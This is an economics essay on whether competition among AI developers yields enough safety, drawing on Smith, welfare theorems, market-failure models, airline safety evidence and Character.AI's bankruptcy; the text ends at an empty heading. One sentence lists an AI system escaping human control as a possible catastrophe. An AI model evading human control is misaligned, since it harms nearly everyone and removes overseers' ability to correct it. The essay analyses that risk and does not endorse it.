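# Adam Smith's invisible hand, market failure and whether competing AI developers will make AI safe enough

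## What Adam Smith said and what economists later proved

The Scottish philosopher Adam Smith (1723–1790) used the metaphor of an invisible hand for self-interested action that promotes a public end the actor did not intend. Later economists used it for a much larger claim, that competitive markets turn private gain into public benefit. In the twentieth century they worked out conditions under which a version of that claim is true.

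The claim now bears on artificial intelligence. A handful of frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that train AI models at or near the most capable level, compete for customers, investors and staff, and each chooses how much to spend on making its models safe. Without coordination (an agreement, common standard or law that binds several of them at once), they might supply enough safety or too little. Citing the invisible hand or market failure isn't enough to settle which, though people who expect enough safety sometimes cite the first as if it were, and people who expect too little sometimes do the same with the second. The reasons go back to what Smith wrote.

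### Smith's three uses of the phrase

The phrase "invisible hand" appears three times in Smith's works. He first used it in an essay on the history of astronomy, probably written in his youth, which his friends Joseph Black and James Hutton published in 1795, after his death. The passage is about how early peoples made sense of nature, not about economics. They felt no need of a god to explain why fire burns or heavy bodies fall, but they attributed thunder, lightning and storms to "the invisible hand of Jupiter". The hand here disturbs the ordinary course of things, and belief in it is a superstition that philosophy later displaces.

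The second use is in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Smith's 1759 book on ethics. A proud landlord looks over his fields and imagines eating the whole harvest himself, but his stomach holds no more than a peasant's. The rest goes to the people who cook for him, furnish his palace and make his trinkets. Smith concludes that an invisible hand leads the rich to make "nearly the same distribution of the necessaries of life" as an equal division of the land would have made. This claim about who gets to eat depends on the limited size of the stomach, so it has some force for grain but very little for things a rich man can accumulate without limit.

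Smith's third and famous use of the phrase is in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), in a chapter against restrictions on imports. He argues first that a merchant who expects about the same profit at home and abroad will keep his capital at home, where he can watch it, knows whom to trust and knows the laws if someone cheats him. Smith's example is an Amsterdam merchant who ships corn from Königsberg to Lisbon and pays extra to bring some of it through Amsterdam so that he can see it. Smith thinks the same capital employs more of the country's people at home than abroad. He then argues that the merchant will put his capital wherever the product will be worth most, since his profit depends on it. The country's annual revenue is the value of everything it produces, so each merchant raises that revenue as far as he can while thinking only of his own security and gain. Smith writes that the merchant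 is "led by an invisible hand to promote an end" he did not intend.

Smith's immediate conclusion is only that the state need not steer capital into home industry by banning foreign goods. He also hedges, saying that a man who pursues his own interest "frequently" promotes society's interest, and that it is not "always" the worse for society that he did not intend to.

The other passage that people quote in this connection does not contain the phrase "invisible hand". In *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour*, an early chapter of the same book, Smith observes that a person in a civilised society needs the help of a great many people but has time in a whole life to make only a few friends, so he cannot rely on benevolence for his dinner. He gets it from the butcher, the brewer and the baker by appealing to "their regard to their own interest". This explains why strangers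 serve one another, but Smith does not claim here that all their bargains together produce the best possible result. His example is also a favourable case for markets, because anyone who buys bread finds out the same day whether it was good and can go elsewhere tomorrow.

### How the phrase grew

Kennedy (2009), in *Adam Smith and the Invisible Hand*, argues that Smith used the metaphor modestly, in a remark about merchants, and that economists from the 1930s and 1940s onwards turned it into a general law of markets. In his account, Paul Samuelson and Milton Friedman used it to support mathematical accounts of capitalism, and Friedrich Hayek used it to support his idea of spontaneous order. Samuelson's 1948 textbook was important in spreading the new version. In it he attributed to Smith the view that each individual, by seeking only his own selfish good, achieves "the best good of all",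 so that almost any government interference must do harm. Samuelson did not endorse this view and called it an "unguarded conclusion", as quoted in *The Cambridge (and Chicago's) Oral Tradition of the IH metaphor* (2013), a post on the blog Adam Smith's Lost Legacy. But the wording of that conclusion was Samuelson's, and Smith had written that a person pursuing his own interest "frequently" promotes society's.

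Scholars still disagree about how much the metaphor meant to Smith. In 2000 the economist William Grampp listed nine interpretations, including competition, the price mechanism, providence and a joke; eLearning for Educators' *invisible hand* (2009) reprints the list. Grampp tied the phrase closely to the merchant who keeps his capital at home and so strengthens the nation's defence. Minowitz, in *Adam Smith's Invisible Hands* (2004), objects that this reading is too narrow and that the phrase stands for a range of processes by which societies prosper in ways that individuals neither intend nor understand. Smith's wording is some support for this broader reading, because he writes that the hand leads the merchant in this "as in many other cases". Smith therefore thought the pattern was common, but he did not say how common, and he offered no test for telling when it holds and when it fails.

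### Fire walls and banks

He did, however, describe cases where it fails. In Book II of *The Wealth of Nations* he proposes that the law forbid banks to issue notes for less than five pounds. He argues that people examine a five-pound note and refuse it if they doubt the issuer, but accept a sixpenny note without checking. Small notes therefore let people with bad credit set up as bankers, and when these "beggarly bankers" fail, poor people holding their notes lose money.

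Smith concedes that restricting which notes bankers may issue violates natural liberty, since it can stop a banker from issuing a note that his neighbour is willing to accept. He defends the restriction anyway, because governments ought to restrain uses of liberty "which might endanger the security of the whole society". He compares it to the law that requires builders to put up party walls, the thick shared walls that stop fire from spreading between adjoining houses. An owner who leaves out the wall saves its full cost, while his neighbours bear part of the fire risk.

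The same chapter, however, ends with an argument for competition. Once the law has banned small notes and made every note payable at once in coin, Smith would leave banking "in all other respects perfectly free", and he thinks that having more banks makes the public safer. Rivals are always ready to collect a bank's notes and present them for payment together, so each bank has to be careful how many it issues. And when many banks share the business, the failure of any one of them matters less. Econlib's *Wealth of Nations, Book 2* concludes that many issuing banks and full convertibility keep bankers prudent, which is correct but omits the ban on small notes. In Smith's argument, competition disciplines bankers because the law already imposes both rules and because notes return to the bank that issued them. His point about failures also assumes that the damage is proportional to the size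 of the bank that fails.

Smith was still wary of regulation. He distrusted statesmen who thought they could direct other people's capital, and he also distrusted merchants, whose meetings he expected to end in a conspiracy against the public. Jacob Viner concluded in 1927 that Smith was "not a doctrinaire advocate of laissez faire" and would have given government more to do if it became more competent and more honest (quoted in Conversable Economist's *the wealth of nations whats it all about*, 2026). Smith had no general account of when private interest serves the public.

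### The first welfare theorem

The first welfare theorem supplies one. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu each published a general version in 1951. It says that competitive markets reach an outcome in which nobody can gain without another losing, provided that certain conditions hold. Economists call such an outcome efficient, or Pareto efficient after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. The theorem has these main conditions:

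- Firms and buyers take prices as given, because each is too small to move them.
- Markets are complete. Everything that people care about has a price, including future deliveries and insurance against whatever might happen.
- There are no externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction and that its price does not reflect.
- Buyers and sellers share the same information about what they are trading.

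There is also a technical condition, that people can always think of something they would like a little more of.

The proof is short and shows how each condition is used. Suppose markets have settled and some other feasible arrangement would make one person better off and nobody worse off. Let p be the list of prices, x what a person has now and x′ what that person would have under the alternative. For whoever gains, x′ must cost more than x at the current prices (p·x′ > p·x), or that person would have bought it already. For everybody else, x′ must cost at least as much as x, since a cheaper bundle that was just as good would have left money over for something better. Summed over everyone, the alternative costs more than the income of the whole economy. But that income is the value of what people owned at the start plus the profits of the firms, and the firms have already chosen the most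 profitable production at these prices. No feasible plan is worth more, so the alternative cannot be feasible.

That argument depends on every condition. If a firm can move prices, it no longer picks the plan that is most valuable at given prices. If something has no price, the sums do not include it. If my neighbour's smoke affects me, how well off I am no longer depends only on what I bought. And if I do not know what I am buying, my choice is weak evidence of what I prefer.

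The theorem has two limits that are easy to miss. First, an efficient outcome need not be fair. An economy in which one person owns nearly everything can be efficient, so the theorem doesn't support what Smith said about the landlord's grain. The second limit matters more for AI. The theorem is proved by contradiction, and if one of its conditions fails, the proof no longer works and the outcome may be inefficient. The theorem doesn't show whether the market then produces too much or too little of something, or by how much.

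### Kinds of market failure

Economists call it market failure when one of the conditions does not hold and the outcome is inefficient as a result.

A firm has market power when it can influence the market price instead of having to take it as given. The only petrol station for thirty miles, for example, can charge more than competing stations would, and sells less petrol as a result.

Externalities can be harmful or beneficial. A household that burns wet wood saves on its heating while the neighbours breathe the smoke, so there is too much smoke. A flu vaccination also protects the patient's colleagues, who pay nothing for it, so too few people get vaccinated. A tax or liability rule internalises a harmful externality when it makes whoever causes the harm pay for it.

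A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. Street lighting is the usual example. Each resident does best if the others pay for it, so it may never be installed.

Some markets that people need do not exist. A student who trains for a trade cannot buy insurance against the trade disappearing in ten years, so some people avoid training that would have been worth the risk.

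Information asymmetry means that one side of a transaction knows something about quality or risk that the other cannot observe. For example, a mechanic knows whether a car's brakes need replacing, but the driver does not. The driver may pay for an unnecessary repair, or stop trusting mechanics and put off an urgent one.

A contest is competition for a prize that depends on being ahead of rivals, so one competitor's gain in position is another's loss. When a school with a hundred places admits children by entrance exam, parents who pay for tutoring can move their own child up the list, but tutoring doesn't add places, so parents as a group may well buy too much of it.

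In each example, we could tell the direction of the error only from details of the case, such as who breathes the smoke or how many places the school has. Knowing that a condition had failed would not have been enough.

### When several things go wrong at once

Real markets usually have more than one of these failures, and they interact. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that if one condition for the best outcome cannot be met, meeting the others is in general no longer desirable. Fixing one failure while another remains can therefore make things worse.

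For example, suppose cement costs 20 a tonne to make, and buyers will take 100 − P tonnes at a price of P. Competing factories would drive the price down to 20 and sell 80 tonnes. A factory with no rivals would make the most profit by charging 60 and selling 40 tonnes. Now suppose each tonne also does d worth of damage to people living nearby, and nobody pays for it. The best output, counting that damage as a cost, is 80 − d tonnes.

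| Damage per tonne | Best output | Output under competition | Output under monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 80 (slightly too much) | 40 (far too little) |
| 40 | 40 | 80 (twice too much) | 40 (exactly right) |
| 60 | 20 | 80 (four times too much) | 40 (twice too much) |

Breaking up the monopoly helps in the first row and does harm in the other two. Which row applies depends on d, which the theory doesn't determine, so someone has to measure it. The monopoly can also err in either direction.

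Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz, in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (1986), examined how much damage results when the second and fourth conditions fail. They found that when information is imperfect or markets are incomplete, a competitive economy is almost never efficient, even by a lenient standard that counts only improvements a government could make with no better information than the traders have. Some set of taxes and subsidies that meets this standard could nearly always make everybody better off.

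The reason is that ordinary choices have side effects. Under the first theorem's assumptions, if my purchases push up the price of bread, other buyers lose exactly what the bakers gain, so the effects cancel out. With imperfect information, they may not. Fire insurers, for example, cannot see how careful a household is, so they charge careful and careless households the same. A family that buys a smoke alarm makes a claim less likely and so lowers everyone's premium by a tiny amount, but it has no reason to consider that benefit to others when deciding whether to buy one. A small subsidy for alarms could therefore leave all the policyholders better off, even though the government knows no more about their habits than the insurers do.

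This result refutes the idea that competition among AI companies must produce the right amount of safety because markets are efficient, since AI markets have plenty of imperfect information. But Greenwald and Stiglitz prove only that some intervention would help. Which one, and in which direction, depends on the case (a subsidy for smoke alarms, but perhaps a tax on candles), and their proof doesn't cover whether an actual government would find the right one or want to. An argument from "AI markets are imperfect" to "AI developers supply too little safety" also has to explain how the imperfections lead to too little safety.

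### Too little safety compared with what?

That person has also left two words undefined, "safety" and "too little".

AI safety covers a wide range of harms. Some fall on the customer, as when a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine or a coding assistant leaves a security hole in the customer's software. The customer may notice and switch to a competitor, as they might leave a baker who sold them bad bread. Other harms fall on people who bought nothing, as when a fraudster uses a model to write convincing messages to pensioners or a criminal uses one to break into a hospital's computers. The most extreme harms are catastrophes that could hurt nearly everyone, such as an epidemic that someone started with a model's help or an AI system that escapes human control. The company and its staff would suffer too, but they would bear only a small share of the loss. Competition could easily produce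 plenty of safety for customers and very little protection against catastrophes, and a single verdict on "AI safety" would then be wrong about one of them.

As for "too little", there are at least three levels with which to compare what developers do.

The lowest bar is the level of safety that serves each firm's own interests, given what its rivals are doing and a correct view of the risks. A firm misses this level only by mistake, for instance because it underrates the danger.

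The joint-profit benchmark is the level of safety that would maximise the developers' combined profit, including the effects each developer has on the others. In a race to the bottom, each developer lowers its safety to keep up with its rivals. They fall short of the benchmark and end up where none of them wanted to be, even though each is responding sensibly to the others.

The social optimum is the level that is best when everyone's gains and losses count. Developers can meet the joint-profit benchmark and still fall short of the social optimum, because their combined profit leaves out harm to people who are neither customers nor shareholders.

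The social optimum is not always the highest of these three. Suppose a developer is considering a safety test that costs $10 million. Here are three versions of the case, again with invented figures in millions of dollars.

| What the test does | Gain to the firm | Effect on rivals | Gain to everyone else | Worth $10m to the firm? | To the developers together? | To society? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
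| Prevents an accident that would scare customers away from all AI | 6 | +5 | 20 | No | Yes (11) | Yes (31) |
| Wins customers from rivals and protects the public well | 12 | −8 | 9 | Yes | No (4) | Yes (13) |
| Wins customers from rivals and protects hardly anyone | 12 | −8 | 3 | Yes | No (4) | No (7) |

In the first case, a firm acting alone skips a test that it should run by either of the wider benchmarks, and an agreement among the developers would fix this. In the second, a competing firm runs a test that is worth its cost to society, but developers who agreed to maximise their combined profit would drop it. In the third, a firm runs a test that is not worth its cost to society, perhaps because customers like the look of it, so competition leads to too much of that kind of safety spending.

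Under-provision therefore means less safety than a named benchmark, and the remedy depends on the benchmark. If developers fall short only of the level that would maximize their joint profit, merging them all would in principle fix the problem. But the merged company would have the same reason to neglect harm to outsiders as the separate companies had.

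## The case that competition makes AI safer

People who expect competition to make AI safe enough usually start by arguing that customers will pay more for reliable models. A bank, for example, will pay more for a chatbot that doesn't invent interest rates. A developer can therefore earn money by making its models more reliable, much as Smith's baker earns money by selling good bread.

### Safety that sells

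Much safety work also improves the product. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had learned only to continue a text. If a user asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might answer with a list of similar requests. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described a fix in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Contractors wrote good answers to users' requests, and the model learned to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. OpenAI then trained the first model to give answers that the second scored highly.

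The contractors preferred the answers of a small model with this training to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. When a task required sticking to a given text, the retrained models made things up about half as often. They also wrote fewer toxic replies when asked to be respectful. OpenAI soon made the retrained models the default on its paid service, without needing a law or an agreement with its rivals.

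But Ouyang and colleagues found that when a user asked for toxic text, the retrained models wrote more toxic replies than GPT-3 did. The training had made the models better at doing what users want, and some users want to harm people who are not customers.

### A model of who pays for reliability

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how much safety this kind of demand would produce. One provider rents a language model to several competing client firms, for example travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty, and the provider bears none of that cost directly. They move in this order:

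1. The provider chooses how much safety training to do, which benefits every client.
2. Each client bargains separately with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each client chooses how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The clients compete by choosing how much to sell.

Tsoy measures safety training by the amount of data used. An agency's cost per booking is a + b/s^β, where s is the amount of safety data behind its chatbot, b is the cost of accidents, and β is how quickly more data reduces them. The agency's own data counts fully towards s, while the provider's counts at a discount because it suits the agency's work less well. If data costs λ per unit, the agency adds data until s = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)), where A is the profit it loses when its cost per booking rises by one unit.

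A is larger for one competing agency than for all the agencies acting together, because an agency whose costs rise loses customers to its rivals, and that loss hurts the agency much more than the group. Each agency therefore invests more in safety than it would if the agencies maximized their joint profit, since part of the return comes from customers it wins from its rivals.

Tsoy also calculates the level that would maximise market welfare, which is the industry's profit plus what consumers gain from their purchases. The illustrative figures below apply the formulas to services that are moderately close substitutes (Tsoy's γ = 0.5), with β = 1. They are scaled so that the joint-profit level with two clients is 100.

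| Number of client firms | Safety that maximises joint profit | Safety that competing clients choose | Safety that maximises market welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 115 | 132 |
| 5 | 63 | 95 | 99 |
| 12 | 33 | 72 | 69 |

The clients choose more safety than the joint-profit benchmark in every row, and by a wider margin as their number grows. But the level they choose falls as clients are added, because each has a smaller business and so gains less from avoiding accidents. Two or five clients invest less in safety than would maximize market welfare, and twelve invest slightly more. Tsoy's measure of market welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, so the social optimum would be higher than the figures in the last column.

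The provider may invest too little in safety even by the joint-profit benchmark. It gains from safety only through higher fees, and it has already paid for the training when bargaining starts, so each client can hold out for a share of the benefit. Suppose that bargaining power is equal, that clients pay a flat subscription, and that the provider's data counts for only its square root in a client's own work. As long as the clients are still adding their own data, the provider then collects about a quarter of the data that would be best for the group. The clients would pay for more if they acted together, but each bargains alone. In this range they make up the shortfall themselves at greater expense, so the finished chatbots are no less safe. Safety suffers only where the provider should do more than the clients would do on their own.

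Tsoy finds that a legal minimum never lowers safety investment, although a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. The analysis covers everyday errors that become steadily rarer with more data, not catastrophes. It also has little bearing on rivalry among frontier developers, because the main model has only one developer, whose clients compete with each other.

### Many developers, many methods

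Friedrich Hayek's argument for competition is more about the developers themselves. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) he argued that nobody has all the knowledge an economy needs, because it is scattered among people who each know a small part of it. His best-known example is tin. If a mine closes or someone finds a new use for the metal, its price rises, and buyers use less of it without having to know why. A planner would first have to gather all that knowledge, much of which never appears in statistics.

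Nobody yet knows which methods will keep a very capable model safe, and the engineers who work on a particular model know the most about it. If a government or a single merged company chose one method for everybody, a flaw in it would affect every model. Independent developers can try several methods, and each has a motive to find and publicise flaws in its rivals' products.

As an invented example, suppose five developers each try a different safeguard, and each safeguard independently has an even chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 31 in 32, while a planner who backs a single safeguard has one chance in two. If everyone can then copy the safeguard that works, competition is much safer than the single plan. But if one unsafe model is enough to cause a catastrophe, all five safeguards must work from the start, and the chance of that is 1 in 32. In 1983 the economist Jack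 Hirshleifer distinguished "best-shot" goods, which depend on the most successful contributor, from "weakest-link" goods, which depend on the least successful. Hayek's argument is strong when safety is a best-shot good, but when it is a weakest-link good, more independent developers can mean more risk.

The numbers slightly overstate the case on both sides. A planner could pay for five trials instead of one. Developers also copy one another's training methods, so their safeguards are likely to fail together more often than independent ones would. Hayek's tin users respond to a price, but nobody charges developers for putting outsiders at risk, so the market gives them no comparable signal about that risk.

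### The race to the top

Anthropic makes a more deliberate version of the case. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants safety to be "something on which AI companies compete", and calls the result a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says the company tries to show that a developer can build carefully and still succeed commercially. Once one developer has done that, its rivals can no longer argue that they can't afford the same precautions. Customers, staff and regulators may start to expect these precautions, so the rivals adopt them too, and the first developer has to find something better to stay ahead.

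In a race to the top, it is hard to get a developer to go first. If rivals copy a precaution within weeks, the developer that paid to invent it soon loses any customers it gained, so a company that only wanted profit would often wait for somebody else. A company that also wants its rivals to be safer will be glad when they copy it, but unlike Smith's merchant, it intends the public benefit. The race to the top therefore relies less on the invisible hand than the rest of the case does.

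The rivals may also decide not to follow. Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, applies a standard result about product quality to two airlines on the same route. Suppose the safer one charges $10 more and each of its flights has a one-in-a-million lower chance of crashing. Passengers who value avoiding a crash at more than $10 million choose it, and the rest fly with the cheaper airline. Both airlines earn more this way than if they were equally safe, because equally safe airlines could compete only on price. Competition can thus produce one careful firm and one careless one even when buyers know how safe each product is. Airline passengers who choose the careless firm mostly risk their own lives, but customers of a careless AI developer may add to a risk that everyone shares.

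Amodei concedes that commercial incentives can also spur a race to the bottom, and he now wants developers to slow down together.

### What a crash costs an airline

Savage finds that airlines hardly ever compete openly on safety, and that statisticians usually cannot distinguish the safety records of similar airlines in the same region. He thinks airlines expect that passengers won't notice extra safety and so won't pay for it. That leaves the fear of a crash as the main commercial reason to be careful.

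Savage writes an airline's expected safety cost per flight as e(S) + (1 − S)D. S is the chance that the flight avoids a crash, e(S) is what the airline spends on precautions such as pilot training and maintenance, and D is what a crash would cost the airline. Even an airline that cares only about its own costs adds precautions until the next one costs more than it saves in expected crash losses. The airline's level of care therefore depends on D, which includes compensation, higher insurance premiums and lost customers, but not the whole loss to society.

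Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, measured the part of D that comes from reputation. Airlines can insure against most of the direct costs of a crash, but not against losing passengers afterwards. Borenstein and Zimmerman compared how many passengers an airline carried after a crash with an estimate of how many it would have carried otherwise. They found little or no difference for crashes before the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, and only weak signs of one for later crashes. They also looked at share prices, because a company's market value should fall by as much as investors expect the crash to cost it. The falls in market value were statistically significant but averaged only about $4.5 million. A crash that killed a hundred people would cost society more than twenty times as much, even if each life were valued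 at only $1 million.

In *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (1989), Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney separated crashes by cause and found that an airline's shares fell when the airline was at fault, for instance through pilot error, but did not fall significantly when it was not. This is good evidence that investors do more than panic at bad news. In *Market forces and airline safety*, however, Scheraga and Ornstein attributed the large share price movements they found after accidents to the use of airline stocks as short-term investments. They concluded that the losses do not directly motivate airlines to be safer.

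Flying has nevertheless become very safe. Higgins, in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, puts the risk of dying on a US airline over a recent five-year period at almost zero, and gives much of the credit to airlines sharing safety data. Airlines also need licences and face inspections and official crash investigations. The share-price studies cannot separate the effect of these rules from the effect of competition, but the small losses they found make it unlikely that reputation was the main reason flying became safe. Like Smith's bankers, airlines compete under rules that limit how careless they can be.

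Aviation has been cautious with AI as well. Hunt (2020), in *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, used the industry as a case study of whether competition leads companies to adopt AI before it is safe, and found little sign of a race to the bottom. Gupta (2020), summarizing the study in *Research summary*, describes a measured approach that starts with non-critical uses. Hunt also points out that AI developers revise their products much faster than aircraft makers, and that machine-learning models are harder to inspect than ordinary software. So an AI developer could not simply adopt aviation's slow process of testing and certification.

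Reputation gives airlines a reason to be safe because everybody hears about a crash and investigators can usually establish who was at fault. Insurers pay most of the direct costs and can charge a careless airline more afterwards. The industry also survives a crash, so passengers can choose another airline and engineers can fix what went wrong.

### The failure of Character.AI

Character.AI, a company that lets people chat with artificial characters, might seem to prove that the market punishes unsafe AI. Two former Google employees launched it in 2021, and by March 2023 investors valued it at $1 billion. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, from Florida, sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months in intimate conversations with its chatbots. Other families also sued. Reporters had found chatbots on the platform that romanticised suicide, although the company described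 the platform as safe for children aged 13 and over. Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, says the company dealt with safety problems only in reaction to events. It filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026.

The lawsuits did change how the company behaved. It added pop-ups that direct users to mental health resources, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and settled five cases, including Garcia's, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). These changes came after the harm, and mostly under pressure from courts and regulators.

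Paying customers seem to have cared much less. In a sworn statement to the bankruptcy court, the chief executive put subscription revenue at $0.6 million a month in January 2024 and $2.8 million in August 2026, according to Rijo's *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026). Revenue grew more than fourfold over a period that includes all the lawsuits. The company credits marketing among other things, and revenue might have grown faster if the company had had a better reputation. Many employees did leave, but the company said they left because they doubted it would survive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

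The company's main problem was the cost of running its models. From January to August 2026 it spent $56.1 million on computing, or about $7 million a month, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. It would have lost money even with no salaries or legal costs. The company told the court that legal costs had contributed to its failure. According to Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, it also said that the business was unsustainable even without those costs.

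The lawsuits may have hurt Character.AI more by deterring investors. Other AI companies lose large sums and survive because someone keeps lending or investing, but Rijo reports that lawsuits and regulators scared Character.AI's investors away. Without the lawsuits, the company might have raised more money and lasted longer. CNN reports that it had assets of between $50 million and $100 million when it filed for bankruptcy, and Disney had agreed to pay $20 million for some of its intellectual property. People who invested at a valuation of $1 billion therefore stand to lose most of their money, and other investors may now ask more questions about child safety. But they could just as easily conclude from the company's accounts that they should avoid companies with high computing bills.

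### Which AI harms are like plane crashes

AI harms share the features of a plane crash to very different degrees.

| Harm | Do people notice it? | Can they trace it to one developer? | Could an insurer cover it? | Can the industry survive and learn from it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's chatbot gives a customer wrong advice | Usually | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| A coding assistant leaves a security hole in a customer's software | Often only after an attack | Sometimes | Partly | Yes |
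| A companion chatbot harms a vulnerable user | Often late | Yes, but the cause is open to dispute | Partly | Yes |
| A fraudster uses a model to write to pensioners | Yes, but not that AI was involved | Rarely | Partly | Yes |
| Someone starts an epidemic with a model's help | Yes | Perhaps not | Not in full | Perhaps not |

Wrong advice from a company's chatbot is the AI harm that most closely matches Tsoy's model. Much like the travel agencies in that model, the company can see complaints, knows which developer's AI it rents and can switch to another. The case for competition is good for harms of this kind, and a developer that neglects them will probably lose business.

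The argument that competition makes AI safer fits fraud poorly, even though fraud is common and each case is small. A pensioner who loses her savings to a convincing message doesn't know which model wrote it, so no developer loses a customer. Thousands of such cases could damage a developer's reputation less than one embarrassing answer to a journalist.

An AI catastrophe would certainly get attention, but by then it might be too late for anyone to respond as airlines do after a crash. By Higgins's count, about 185,000 people have died in civil aviation accidents since powered flight began, and the industry learned from those accidents over more than a century. Reputation only works if customers have time to leave and rivals have time to learn after an accident, and a large enough catastrophe might not leave time for either.

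## The case that developers do not pay for the harm they risk

Lawsuits and lost customers make a developer pay for some of the harm its models do, but seldom all. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, most of the harm falls on patients and taxpayers, even if the developer's reputation suffers. People who expect competing developers to supply too little safety often base their argument on this externality. A company that bears only part of the harm from an accident will spend too little on preventing it, much as Smith's builder might leave out a party wall because a fire would mostly harm his neighbours.

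### How large the shortfall is

Suppose a developer spends s on safety. With no spending, the chance of an accident is p₀, and spending lowers it to p₀e^(−ks), where k is how quickly money reduces the risk. An accident causes total harm worth L. The developer bears a share θ of that harm through damages, lost business and a fall in its own value.

The developer's expected cost is s + θp₀e^(−ks)L. It spends until one more dollar reduces its expected loss by only a dollar, which happens when θkp₀Le^(−ks) = 1, so it spends ln(θkp₀L)/k. Society's expected cost includes everybody's losses, so it is s + p₀e^(−ks)L, and the best spending is ln(kp₀L)/k. The developer therefore spends ln(1/θ)/k less than is best for society. The remaining risk is 1/(θkL) when the developer chooses and 1/(kL) at the social optimum, so the developer leaves 1/θ times the optimal risk.

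In an invented example, the initial risk is 10%, an accident would do $500 billion of harm, and k is 2 per billion dollars, so each billion spent cuts the remaining risk by about 86%.

| Share of the harm the developer bears | Safety spending | Remaining risk | Expected harm | Spending plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the social optimum) | $2.3bn | 0.1% | $0.5bn | $2.8bn |
| 50% | $2.0bn | 0.2% | $1bn | $3bn |
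| 20% | $1.5bn | 0.5% | $2.5bn | $4bn |
| 5% | $0.8bn | 2% | $10bn | $10.8bn |
| 1% | nothing | 10% | $50bn | $50bn |

A developer that bears 5% of the harm spends about $0.8 billion on safety, instead of the $2.3 billion it would spend if it bore all of it, and leaves a risk of 2% instead of 0.1%. Another $1.5 billion would prevent $9.5 billion of expected harm but save the developer less than $0.5 billion. In the table, a developer that bears 50% of the harm does almost as much as society would want, and most of the added risk arises when the share is very small.

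A developer that bears only part of the harm, and gains nothing else from safety, will spend too little on it for any curve where each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. The size of the shortfall depends on the curve. If safety were ten times as easy to buy (k = 20), the developer would underspend by only $0.15 billion, although its remaining risk would still be twenty times the best level.

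The formula also leaves out customers who pay for safety. Suppose that for every dollar the developer spends on safety, it wins back 95 cents in business from its rivals. Safety then costs it 5 cents on the dollar, and because it also bears 5% of the harm, it spends the socially optimal amount. That could easily happen with the travel agencies' chatbots, but it is much less likely with a safeguard against epidemics, which few customers would notice.

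### Safety research as a public good

If a developer publishes a way to stop models from helping with biological weapons, its rivals can use it too, and it doesn't run out. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue that markets may therefore provide too little safety, since a company pays the whole cost of its safety measures but gets only some of the benefits. Each company can also save money by waiting for another to do the work, which economists call free-riding.

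Suppose a research project costs $100 million and would save each of five developers $30 million in expected losses and everyone else $1 billion. No developer would pay for it alone, but it is worth $150 million to the five together, so they would gain by agreeing to share the cost. If it saved each of them only $15 million, or $75 million in total, they would not fund it even if they agreed to maximise their joint profit, although it would still save everyone else $1 billion.

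Developers do some safety research anyway. OpenAI paid for its work on training GPT-3 with human rankings and published the method, because the better product was worth more to OpenAI than the research cost. Companies can also keep their methods secret, which gives them more of the benefit but leaves their rivals' models less safe. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety research also makes models more capable. That gives developers a commercial reason to do it, but it makes sharing the results riskier.

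The shortfall should be worst in research with slow or uncertain benefits that go mostly to others. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes the small improvements companies constantly make to existing training methods from basic research, such as the search for AI systems with mathematically provable safety guarantees. He expects too little basic research. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research prioritized more. The survey is evidence of what experts think, but they could want more research without knowing whether it would be worth its cost.

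Information about misuse is another public good, because everyone else can use a company's warning to defend themselves. After Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its Claude models in a cyberattack, the Takshashila Institution's *AI Safety is a Market Failure* argued that a company that reports misuse risks its valuation and reputation, while competitors that stay silent go unpunished. The article gives no figures for how much a disclosure costs a company, though, and customers might also trust a company more for being open.

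### When outsiders pay for safety

Charities and governments could pay for the missing safety work. Some people in AI safety worry that this would only replace work companies would have done anyway. In the example above, a developer that bears 5% of the harm stops spending once the risk is down to 2%. If a charity spends $0.5 billion on the same kind of work, the developer cuts its own budget from $0.8 billion to $0.3 billion, and the risk stays at 2%. The charity would have to spend more than $0.8 billion before the risk fell.

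The charity's work fully displaces the developer's here only because the charity does exactly what the developer would have done. If research made safety cheaper by doubling k, the developer would spend about $0.6 billion instead of $0.8 billion, but the risk would still fall to 1%. Outside work on problems that developers ignore does not displace any of theirs.

Another version of the worry is that outside work that prevents small, visible incidents may also reduce the pressure to prevent larger ones, because small incidents alarm companies and governments and make them do more about safety. Both versions rest on simple models of how companies react, not on data about their budgets. But they give a charity good reason to ask what a developer would do without the charity's money.

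### Markets, courts and regulators

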